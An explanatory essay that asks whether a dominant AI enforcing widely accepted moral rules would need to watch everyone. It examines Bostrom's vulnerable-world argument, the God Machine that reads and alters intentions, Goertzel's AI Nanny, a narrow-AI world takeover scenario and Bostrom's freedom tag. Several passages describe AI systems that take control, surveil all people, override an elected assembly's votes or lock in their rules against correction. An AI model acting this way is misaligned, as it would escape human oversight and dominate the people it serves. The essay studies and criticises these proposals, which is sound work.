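# Does a dominant AI that enforces accepted moral policies need surveillance?

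## Why enforcing moral rules seems to need surveillance

Several writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that a single AI system, more powerful than any rival, should prevent the worst things people can do to one another. It would enforce a short list of rules that nearly everyone already accepts and would not interfere otherwise. The idea appeals to people who fear engineered pandemics but do not want a machine deciding how everyone should live. However, such an AI would seem to need to monitor what everyone is doing in order to stop every would-be mass murderer, and many people would refuse protection that required this.

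Suppose the world's governments give an AI the job of enforcing one rule, that nobody may release an engineered virus. If a trained biologist buys equipment, rents a room and starts work on one, the AI has to stop that person before the virus leaves the room. It does not know in advance which biologist to look for, or whether to look for a biologist at all, so it seems to need to watch everyone.

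### The enforcer and its rules

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a set of copies acting as one, that no other actor can overpower. Writers on the subject often call it a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term more broadly, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, so a world republic or a world dictatorship would also qualify. The AI version would most likely be a superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom suggested that such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions. It may still see everything people do, even if nobody notices it.

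An accepted moral policy is a rule of conduct that nearly all affected parties endorse now, such as the ban on releasing engineered pandemics. A limited enforcement design, also called a bounded policy-based design, has the AI enforce a fixed list of such policies and leave every other decision to people. The AI's remit is the set of acts its makers authorise it to prevent and the means they let it use. The list of acts can be narrow even when the permitted means are very broad. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, for instance, proposes a narrow list, under which an AI would stop invasions and large-scale bioterror but leave one-off murders to ordinary states. An AI with an even narrower list, covering only viruses, could still have permission to read every message on Earth to find them.

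A short list is attractive partly because it may avoid lock-in, a decision about values or institutions that later generations can't reverse. The main rival proposal for what a dominant AI should do is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under CEV, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, wherever those wishes agree.

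The idea of an enforcer with few duties is older than AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended the minimal or "night-watchman" state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that such a state only protects the rights of life, liberty, property and contract. It does not redistribute income, make people moral or save them from themselves. It still needs some sort of monopoly on force, so it suppresses or supervises anyone else who would enforce rights by force. Nozick also held that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person no matter how much good would result. For example, one may not kill an innocent person even to stop somebody else from killing three. If searching an innocent woman's home violates her rights, then on Nozick's view an AI guarding against pandemics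 cannot justify the search by counting the lives it saves. However, he left open a possible exception for "catastrophic moral horror", and a pandemic would be a strong candidate.

Nozick's watchman can also respond to unauthorized force after it has been used, unlike the proposed AI. Nozick thought that a state must at least announce that it will punish everyone "whom it discovers to have used force without its express permission", as quoted in Humanities LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*. An AI guarding against a virus cannot wait until after the act, and most of the case for surveillance rests on this difference.

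### The argument, step by step

The reasoning that leads from the virus to the watching of everyone runs as follows.

1. Some harms cannot be undone or made good afterwards, so an enforcer has to prevent them.
2. To prevent an act, the enforcer must detect it while somebody is still preparing it.
3. To detect the preparations, the enforcer must observe them.
4. Any person might be the one preparing, so the enforcer must observe every person.

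An engineered virus is one of the best examples of the first step. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that a single attack could spread across the world before anyone mounted a defence. They note that omicron, a variant of COVID-19, reached one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. An engineered virus also lends some support to the fourth step, because one determined person is enough to carry out an attack. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they expected AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude. In 2023 the price of gene synthesis was halving about every 15 months, so the number has probably grown since.

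*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the argument. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom regarded the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. In his main thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He argues that states would then have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom was writing about states, but an AI enforcing a ban on such attacks would face the same difficulty.

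### Where the steps can fail

Most law works without the first step. Police catch enough burglars afterwards to discourage others, even though they don't prevent every burglary. Punishment also requires observation, but later and of fewer people, because investigators look at suspects rather than the whole town. Punishment can work for some very large harms too. Bostrom's own example is a worse version of global warming, in which dangerous emissions take time to build up, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and a few polluters escaping punishment doesn't matter much.

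Deterrence fails when one act is enough to cause the harm and the person committing it does not care about the penalty. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual": those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He argues that deterrence would be inadequate against them even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. A real example, described by Hendrycks and his co-authors, is the Aum Shinrikyo cult. In 1995 its members tried to bring about the end of the world by releasing a poison in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800.

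The second step leaves out the possibility of making the act impossible or harmless. A fence along a cliff stops people from falling whether or not anyone watches them. For the virus, the equivalent might be a DNA synthesis machine that cannot assemble dangerous sequences, or ventilation that destroys airborne viruses so reliably that a release infects hardly anyone. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability ends once protective technology becomes good enough and cheap enough, though he doubts that such protection is possible against every weapon. Some observation may still be needed, since a machine that blocks certain sequences has to check each one, but an order for DNA reveals very little about how the customer lives.

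The fourth step's inference from "any person might do it" to "every person must be observed" is too quick. Anyone might want to build an atomic bomb, but nobody can build one without several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments can guard those materials and ignore most of the population. A chokepoint is a scarce material, machine or service that a harmful project requires and that somebody can control without watching people in general. Bostrom suggests creating one in biology by having a small number of closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He would also add background checks and monitoring of staff in some laboratories, so a chokepoint still involves watching people, but only those who work near the danger.

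Chokepoints also have limits. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that benchtop DNA synthesis machines could let buyers avoid gene synthesis companies' screening. In Bostrom's glass-and-battery world there is no chokepoint, because the ingredients are already in every home by the time someone has the dangerous idea.

The third step is the hardest to deny. If the enforcer must detect preparations, it must take in some information about them. But a critic can still deny that a machine taking in information is the kind of surveillance people fear.

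### What people mean by "surveillance"

Arguments about surveillance often fail to distinguish observation, disclosure, and the power to act on what is learned. Observation occurs when a machine takes in data about a person, whether or not any human sees it. Disclosure occurs when information about a person reaches a human or an institution. The power to act is the ability of an official, or of the AI itself, to do something to the person because of what was learned. Surveillance is systematic observation of identifiable people, with or without disclosure.

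Scholars define surveillance in slightly different ways. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines it as regular, methodical attention to the details of people's lives in order to influence, manage, protect or direct them. Lyon says expressly that it can make people visible without any operator attending to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* starts from close and sustained attention to a particular person for a particular reason. An AI that scanned all of humanity only for signs of someone assembling a virus would easily meet Lyon's definition. It is less clear that it would be attending to anyone in particular, but the encyclopedia article also counts security cameras in shopping malls as surveillance, and they film everyone who walks past.

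People have disagreed for about two decades over whether observation alone does harm. The American judge Richard Posner argued in a 2005 newspaper article, quoted by the blog TeachPrivacy, that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". He reasoned that a computer is not sentient and that its sifting keeps most private data from human readers. The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, replied that whether a computer or a human examines the data is not the most important issue. Schneier on Security's *Surveillance by Algorithm* also rejects the view that monitoring is a potential invasion of privacy only when a person sees the data.

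Philosophers have a similar disagreement about when people lose privacy. The control account holds that people lose it when they lose control of their information, while the access account holds that they lose it only when someone actually accesses the information. Kevin Macnish, in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, argues that the control account is mistaken. If he is right, intelligence agencies' bulk collection of internet data invaded privacy on a smaller scale than the control account implies.

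A dominant AI complicates both sides of this debate. Posner was defending a filter that screened material before human readers saw it. A dominant AI would do both the reading and the enforcement, and it could understand what it found and act on it without telling anyone. Sealing its records would prevent disclosure but would not limit its power to act on what it knew. The remedy is to restrict its remit, because an AI that can only block the release of viruses has little power over someone's politics or love affairs, however much it has seen of them.

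Some effects of surveillance do not depend on disclosure either. Jeremy Bentham designed his Panopticon prison so that inmates could never tell whether the supervisor was looking, and he expected them to behave as if they were always being watched. People who know an AI is observing them might become guarded in the same way, even if no human ever sees what it observes.

Still, an AI inspector, unlike a human one, could be made to forget what it saw. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests AI investigators that search very widely for self-replicating weapons, report only on those, and then have their memories wiped. Another commenter answers that people will distrust, by default, any promise to search only for bioweapons, and that once the precedent exists, governments will be tempted to use it for other purposes. This commenter concedes that a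 sufficiently transparent AI might ease the problem. The two disagree about whether anyone could verify the wiping and keep the searches from expanding beyond weapons.

### Required by logic, or required in practice

If enforcement logically requires surveillance, then no possible arrangement could enforce the rule without it. The fence is a counterexample, because if nobody can make the virus, the ban holds even if nobody watches anyone.

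The claim that enforcement requires surveillance in practice is weaker but more serious. It means that nothing else would stop enough attempts, given the technology, the materials and the number of people who could do the harm. The forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects to Bostrom that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom can agree, because his argument requires only a few such people, and he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable group.

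A rough calculation shows how much the share of attempts an enforcer must stop depends on the number of people able to release the virus. Suppose that exactly one person in a million would release it if they could, that these people are as likely as anyone else to have the necessary skill, that each tries once, and that every attempt succeeds unless someone stops it. The last column gives the share of attempts the enforcer must stop to have a 90% chance that none succeeds.

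| People able to make the virus | Expected attempts | Share the enforcer must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.03 | None |
| 3 million | 3 | About 96.5% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | About 99.999% |

These assumptions are crude (a cult can recruit the skills it lacks, for example), and the first row is not a reason to relax. But the required reliability differs enormously from row to row. A well-guarded chokepoint might stop 96 or 97 attempts in a hundred. Stopping all but one in a hundred thousand seems to require observing everybody, and even that might not be enough.

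Bostrom also asks how long the weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent activity. Making a virus that requires months of work with unusual equipment leaves traces at the supplier and gives an enforcer time to investigate them. If someone could make one in an afternoon from ordinary kitchen supplies, there would be no specialist supplier to watch, and an enforcer that could neither block the act nor limit its effects would have to monitor people's homes.

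## The God Machine, which prevents grave wrongs by reading intentions

If anyone could make a deadly virus from kitchen supplies, the earliest sign of an attack might be somebody's decision to carry one out. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine an enforcer, the God Machine, that detects such decisions directly, which is about as far as observation can go. It is only a thought experiment, and they doubt that anyone will ever build it. They use it as part of a case for moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people behave better. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with primitive technology, so people care mostly about those near them and about the immediate future, even though states and terrorists can now get weapons of mass destruction.

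### What the machine reads and what it leaves alone

The story, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, takes place in 2050. Scientists can alter the genes of human embryos so that outside equipment can measure and control single neurons. Each altered neuron gives off a distinctive electromagnetic signal when it fires, and invisible light of the same frequency can control it. A worldwide network, which has replaced the mobile phone network, collects the signals and passes them to computers trillions of times faster than any from the start of the century. The most powerful of these computers, which teaches and improves itself, is the God Machine. It monitors every person's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

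The God Machine's designers wanted to leave people almost completely free, so it acts only against great harm, injustice and deeply immoral behaviour that would damage a sentient being's interests beyond a certain degree. People can still tell minor lies and cheat on their partners. In the case of murder, it intervenes only once someone has formed the intention to kill and will inevitably go through with it, and the would-be murderer then "changes his mind". By 2050 it hardly ever has to act, because moral enhancement has made people so altruistic and fair that they almost never choose to do serious wrong.

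A later version of the story, in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016), differs in some details. The machine would permit petty theft and tax evasion but prevent murder, torture and rape. It intervenes when a person is about to decide on one of these graver acts or immediately afterwards, and it either reverses the decision or makes the person forget the whole thing. Persson and Savulescu set this threshold because they hold that interfering with someone's freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

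The threshold limits what the machine does to people but not what it observes. To find the few murderous intentions, it has to read everything else that people think. A crime novelist spends months planning killings, and a woman who is furious with her brother may picture pushing him down the stairs. These thoughts differ from intentions in how they connect with the person's beliefs, wishes and other plans, so the machine has to read those as well. It also has to read them continuously, because a decision can take a second. Cameras and intercepted letters reveal what people do and tell each other, but the God Machine would also learn what they had decided never to do or tell. Persson and Savulescu are not troubled by this, since believers don't accuse an omniscient God of violating their privacy, but whether unseen observation by a machine invades privacy is a separate dispute.

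Because it observes so much, the machine needs no chokepoint and would work even in Bostrom's world of glass-and-battery bombs. However, it would miss accidents. If a laboratory technician dropped a vial of engineered virus, there would be no murderous intention to detect. Persson and Savulescu suggest that one could imagine the machine preventing unintentional acts too, but it would then need information about the vial as well as the technician's mind.

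### A poisoning, stopped early or late

Suppose a pharmacist wants to kill his business partner. For weeks he resents the man and daydreams about his death, and the machine registers all of this but does not intervene. One night he works out a dose and resolves to put it in the partner's coffee the next morning. Once nothing else will stop him, the machine alters the activity of some of his neurons, and he decides against it or wakes up with no memory of the plan. The machine has observed all of this but disclosed none of it, so the police never hear of the plan, and the pharmacist himself may not know that anything happened to him.

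It is less clear how the machine changes the pharmacist's mind. Philosophers commonly explain an intention by a desire and a belief: he intends to use the poison because he wants his partner dead and believes the poison will kill him. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (Young, 2020) questions whether the machine's interventions are even intelligible, given established views of how beliefs, desires, intentions and actions are related. If the machine deletes only the pharmacist's intention, he still has the desire and belief that produced it, so he may well form it again. If the machine also removes his hatred, his change of heart makes sense to him, but the machine has altered much more of him than one decision. It could also persuade him that the poison won't work, but that would be a deception. These problems don't show that the machine would fail to stop murders, and people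 do sometimes drop a plan without knowing why. But they suggest that changing the pharmacist's mind involves more than the story describes.

Sparrow also argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that altering someone's brain differs from giving them a reason to change their mind. A teacher who tells a child not to hurt others must be ready to justify the rule, and the child may later come back with a better argument. Someone who alters another person's brain treats that person as an object, even if the resulting behaviour is the same. The pharmacist never hears a reason to spare his partner, so he has no chance to answer it.

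Waiting until the last moment would not reduce the observation if the machine still worked by changing minds. It would have to follow the whole plan to know when the last moment had come, and it would have to monitor everyone, since anyone might be planning something. An enforcer needs less access to the mind only if it stops the act from outside, for instance by detecting the poison and knocking over the cup, or by releasing a sedative gas when one person attacks another. In the poisoning case, it would need to know what was in the cup but not what the pharmacist wanted. He could think about murder for as long as he liked, and he could still give up the plan by himself until the last second.

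Stopping the act from outside has drawbacks, though. The enforcer has time to knock over a cup, but much less time to stop a bullet or a keystroke that releases a virus. Some innocent acts also look like guilty ones, so the enforcer would either stop some people wrongly or wait longer than was safe. The intended victim may also find out about the plan. Young says that a victim who learned that someone wanted to murder him would see the relationship differently, so he counts keeping the victim unaware as a possible advantage of stopping the plan early. He adds that the victim would have little reason to be afraid during the attack if he knew that the machine always prevented murder. But the partner might be glad to find out, because he could then leave the business.

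### The freedom to do wrong

The objection that people must be free to do wrong is older than the God Machine. The British philosopher John Harris raised it in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010), where he argued that the ability to do right is morally worthless without the freedom to do wrong. He took this idea from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris also argued that the reliable ways of making people more moral are upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking.

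Savulescu and Persson first answered that good people are no less free than bad ones. Someone who always tries to do what she thinks is right acts for reasons, and a drug that made others more like her would not turn them into robots. That may be a fair defence of moral enhancement, but the God Machine overrides people's decisions instead of improving their motives, and Savulescu and Persson accept that it is not a form of moral enhancement.

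They therefore needed another argument for the machine, and they adapted one that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Suppose you weigh the reasons for and against an act and decide to do the right thing. Without your knowledge, your brain contains a device that would have forced this decision on you if you had been about to decide otherwise, but it never has to do anything. You decided for the same reasons as a person with no such device, so you seem to deserve the same praise. If so, responsibility depends on what actually led to the decision, not on what would have happened in other circumstances. A person whom the God Machine never interferes with would be in the same position.

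Harris replied that the device is like a locked door that you don't know about, in that you may be happy to stay in the room, but you are not free to leave. In their 2016 reply, Persson and Savulescu agree that you cannot leave, but insist that you stay freely, because you deliberate just as you would have if the door were unlocked. They then consider a case in which you don't know whether the door is locked and could check, but don't bother because you want to stay anyway. They say it would be strange if your staying freely depended on a fact that you had freely chosen not to find out. Harris also thought their view would refute the principle that "ought" implies "can". They deny this, because a person who ought to stay in the room can stay, whether or not she can leave.

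Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that people can lose a freedom without trying to use it. He recalls that the philosopher John Locke, who first described the locked room, thought the man inside stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go. In one of Harris's own examples, the authorities cancel someone's passport without telling them, and they never try to travel. In another, the God Machine wipes out Harris's ability to speak Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without having had occasion to speak it again. Harris thinks it obvious that each person has lost something.

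He is probably right, but his opponents can agree with him. Frankfurt's device concerns whether someone deserves credit for choosing well, while the passport concerns whether someone has an option. Persson and Savulescu say that people under the machine would lose both the freedom and the ability to commit the gravest wrongs. The remaining dispute is over how much that ability is worth. Being able to travel or speak Italian is good, but it is hard to see how being unable to torture a child makes anyone's life worse. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments on both sides, quotes the 2012 paper's view that any loss would be "outweighed by the fact that there are no victims suffering from serious crimes".

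Harris needs a reason to think otherwise, and one he offers is that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft, and that some acts are too horrific to allow for the sake of the lesson. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) constructs an Aristotelian version of Harris's objection that may escape the God Machine argument, but he finds that its defenders must still explain why the freedom to fall should matter more than people behaving morally.

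Another difference is that everyone knows about the God Machine, whereas Frankfurt's device is secret. Young argues that refraining from a terrible act normally deserves praise because the person knows he could have done it. Under the God Machine, people know they could not, so it becomes hard for others to give them credit or for them to credit themselves. This seems right about a pharmacist who abandons his plan only because the machine would have stopped him. It is less convincing about the large majority who never consider murder, since the machine plays no part in their thinking.

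The problem in Harris's other examples is more about what the machine should prevent than about freedom. Many seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it, and he imagines the God Machine secretly replacing the pills with sugar. These patients would deny that they were planning anything wrong. He also argues that a machine able to make fine moral distinctions would have to think for itself, and could not be relied on to follow its makers' programme. It might decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born without them. The example is deliberately absurd, but an AI judging billions of intentions does need a good deal of moral judgement, and its makers would have to ensure that it never used that judgement to add to the list of wrongs it prevents.

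### A master who never interferes

Sparrow's 2013 reply to the God Machine paper moves the argument from what a person can choose to who has power over whom. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that freedom requires the absence of domination. Pettit describes a slave whose master could thwart all his plans but happens to be kind and never interferes. Most people feel that the slave is still unfree, because he is subject to the master's power even if the master never uses it. Sparrow argues that the God Machine has the same kind of power over everybody, since the techniques that block a murder could control any other motive. On his view, it removes people's freedom altogether, not only their freedom to do grave wrong.

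When Harris made the comparison with slavery, Persson and Savulescu replied that laws restrict freedom too, yet nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves. This is a good answer to the objection that the machine interferes too much. But Sparrow objects to how much it could interfere, and citizens of a decent state can use courts and elections to restrain those who enforce the law.

Sparrow's objection applies to any dominant AI that could extend its own powers, even if it does no surveillance. Pettit's slave is no freer if his master lives abroad and never looks at him, as long as the master can return whenever he likes. An AI that observes nobody today could likewise start watching people tomorrow if no one can overpower it.

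A defender might reply that engineers could build an AI that, unlike a kind master, would never change its mind. If they could prove this, people would no longer depend on the AI's whim. But they would still depend on the engineers having chosen the right rules, and they could not correct those rules afterwards.

Another reply is to give people control over the enforcer. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the God Machine regularly and settle borderline cases. But killing and torturing innocent people would be permanently forbidden, and certain other acts permanently permitted. If members were about to vote to change this, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by pointing out that German democracy brought Hitler to power in 1933. Their proposal is a clear case of lock-in, and it also undermines the assembly as a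 safeguard, because if the machine can change members' minds without their noticing, nobody can tell whether their approval is their own. An AI that could only disable DNA synthesis machines might ignore an assembly's objections, but it could not make the assembly agree with it. The domination is therefore worse when the enforcer can alter minds, though no dominant AI fully escapes the objection.

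Sparrow grants that such an enforcer might be justified all things considered, despite the domination, because the harms at stake are so weighty. People can also be dominated without an enforcer. If tens of thousands of biologists can each start a pandemic, everyone else is at their mercy. But the biologists can at least restrain one another, whereas nobody can restrain a dominant AI.

Sparrow's practical objection is that a technology for changing motives could more easily make people docile than make them act for the right reasons. A society would need strong democratic institutions and educated citizens who respect one another's rights before trusting governments with the technology, and he thinks such a society would probably not need it. That may be true of war and climate change, which are among his examples, but it is less persuasive about a lone attacker with a virus, because even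 a very well-governed country can have one person in it who wants to kill everybody.

### What counts as grossly immoral

In the God Machine story, a highly developed science of morality determines what the machine should prevent. The story gives few details about this science, so Young supplies a working definition. An act is immoral if the majority of a given society's members agree that it is, and grossly immoral if the majority agree that it is grossly immoral. He adopts this definition for brevity and sets aside the deeper question of what makes something immoral. The definition gives "accepted" a precise meaning, because a pollster could in principle find out which acts the majority considers immoral or grossly immoral.

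The definition is precise, but it requires only a majority, which is much less than the near-unanimity that an accepted moral policy requires. If 51% of people thought that helping a dying friend to end her life was grossly immoral, the machine would remove that intention from the other 49%. The definition also refers to a given society, while the machine governs the whole world. Majorities in some societies have regarded sex between men, or leaving the local religion, as a grave wrong, and someone would have to decide whether those judgments applied only in those societies, everywhere or nowhere.

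Young's definition can also conflict with the threshold in the original story, which concerns damage to a sentient being's interests. Most people accept the slaughter of pigs, although it damages the pigs' interests about as badly as anything could. A machine that followed majority opinion would therefore leave slaughterhouses open, but one that applied the threshold literally might close them all.

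Majority opinion is also a weak limit on a machine that can change what people believe. If the machine may prevent whatever most people condemn, it could gain a new power by making more people condemn something. Even if it never did this, it would be enforcing opinions that the moral enhancement programme had helped to shape.

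## The AI Nanny and the high-tech panopticon, which watch everyone

An enforcer that can't read minds can still watch what people do, and two well-known schemes would have machines watch everyone on Earth. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an AI that would look after humanity for up to two centuries. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world describes a wearable device that films whatever its wearer does. Neither scheme needs the new neuroscience that the God Machine would, because cameras, microphones and software that interprets their recordings already exist.

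### An AI Nanny with a 200-year term

Goertzel expected technology to lead to a Singularity, a time when machines far more intelligent than people would transform the world too fast for anyone to predict the result. The Singularity might bring bliss or extinction, and nobody knew how to ensure a good outcome. The AI Nanny would keep the world safe while people worked on that problem.

He starts from the claim that nobody can halt technological progress. As technology improves, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and he asks what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do if they joined forces with terrorists. Meanwhile, people become less able to keep track of what everyone else is developing. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. He makes the protection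 temporary because he considers a permanent brake on technology undesirable.

The Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, though he suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, online and in physical space. It would also control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems.

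The AI Nanny's makers would give it a fixed set of goals. It would have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, prevent any technology that threatened its other goals, and hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to stay open to the suggestion that it was misinterpreting its instructions.

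The AI Nanny would do much more than a limited enforcement design, which would leave curing diseases to people. Its rule about majority opposition resembles a test of acceptance, but the Nanny itself would judge what people would think of actions they had never heard of. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the surveillance if most people objected to it.

Goertzel says little about why the Nanny has to watch everyone. The reason seems to be that it must find dangerous technologies to prevent them, and a small group could be working on one anywhere. But whether the Nanny must watch everyone depends on the technology. If dangerous AI research needs large numbers of specialised chips, for example, an enforcer could watch the chips instead. To answer the objection that worldwide surveillance is too hard to build, Goertzel cites David Brin's *The Transparent Society*, which argues that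 everybody will soon be able to see what everybody else is doing. In Brin's world, however, people can also watch whoever is watching them, and nothing in the Nanny's list of features lets them watch the Nanny.

The 200-year limit is meant to avoid lock-in, although Goertzel admits the number is arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would still have to wait another 180, and they could launch the Nanny again if 200 years weren't enough. His reply to the worry that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it, is "Oops." The Nanny would also hand over to another AI, so people would not get control back even if everything went to plan. His later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny with no time limit that prevents a Singularity for ever.

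Goertzel calls his own idea, the AI Nanny, odious. He compares it to government, which he also finds odious but necessary, and asks critics to name a realistic alternative that is less odious.

### Whether the Nanny is easier to build

The wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports an objection from the AI safety researchers Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who suggested in *Intelligence Explosion* that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. In Yudkowsky's sense, a Friendly AI is one whose goals stay good for humanity even as it makes itself vastly more intelligent.

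Goertzel had already replied to a stronger complaint, that the Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He found this implausible, because the most difficult part of Friendly AI is keeping an AI's goals intact while it rewrites itself, and the Nanny would be barred from rewriting itself quickly. This reply is fair but incomplete. Before giving the Nanny control of the world's robots, its makers would still have to correctly define what counts as a threatening technology, or as an action most people would oppose. Goertzel concedes that the Nanny could misinterpret even an instruction to consider whether it was misinterpreting its instructions. The objection is therefore still serious, because the Nanny avoids one hard problem but not the problem of specifying its goals.

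Alexey Turchin, another writer on AI risk, tries to avoid that problem by replacing the Nanny with narrow AI, programs that have no general intelligence and do particular tasks, such as recognising faces or finding hidden connections in large databases. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China, uses these programs to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. The service then takes over the world and sets up an "AI police" to detect banned AI research and other catastrophic threats. He presents this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent and does not recommend it. The takeover might start a world war, and the resulting government might be corrupt or totalitarian.

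Turchin's version moves the danger from the AI to the people who run it. A face-recognition program won't develop its own goals, but its operators can use it to find dissidents without any risk that it will refuse. He also warns that a highly centralised system often has a blind spot at its centre, which here would be the intelligence service. The plan relies on narrow AI staying ahead of general AI, which is less plausible now that general-purpose models lead the field.

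### The urn of inventions

Bostrom arrives at universal surveillance through a different argument. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

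Whether a black ball destroys civilisation depends partly on how the world is governed. Bostrom calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". States have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between them, and the population includes the apocalyptic residual. States also cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act. An AI that enforced accepted moral policies would fill this gap in policing.

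Surveillance of individuals helps against some black balls much more than others. It helps most in "easy nukes", his name for the world of glass-and-battery bombs, where a tiny minority can do the damage. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a virus that killed billions, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

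In "safe first strike", by contrast, a few powerful states have a strong incentive to attack, perhaps because nobody can hide missile submarines any longer. Watching citizens does little about this and might make it worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that firmly controlled their populations. In "worse global warming", governments can usually rely on punishing polluters afterwards.

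The last type is a technology with a hidden danger that someone could release by accident, such as a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Bostrom thinks this disaster is extremely unlikely but notes that careful scientists make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, an error that searching for plotters would not have prevented.

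The case for watching everyone therefore rests mainly on easy nukes and their biological equivalents. Bostrom makes this case by ruling out the other remedies. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself catastrophic. Secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the idea. Chokepoints and deterrence don't work against easy nukes either, which leaves preventive policing, or intercepting people while they are still preparing an attack.

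He also considers making people less destructive, as Savulescu and Persson hoped to do with moral enhancement. He estimates that halving the number of people who would commit such acts would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Suppose 10,000 people would use it, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the group prevents disaster only if more than 5,000 people are needed. That range covers about 0.3 of the four factors of ten, so the chance is about 7.5%. If a single attacker is enough, the number of attackers has to fall to zero.

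### The freedom tag

Bostrom briefly describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. People may take it off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

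If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", vast office complexes staffed around the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Wearers face arrest or another penalty only if they ignore repeated warnings, which Bostrom expects to be rare. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous clip, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it needs investigating. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people could use such a system.

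Under this scheme, everyone is observed all the time, but only some of what is observed is disclosed. The tag could miss an attack that the God Machine would detect, since somebody could plan one for months without doing anything visible. But the tag's camera could catch the kind of laboratory accident that the God Machine would miss. It would also record whatever people typed or read on their screens, so encrypting messages would not hide them.

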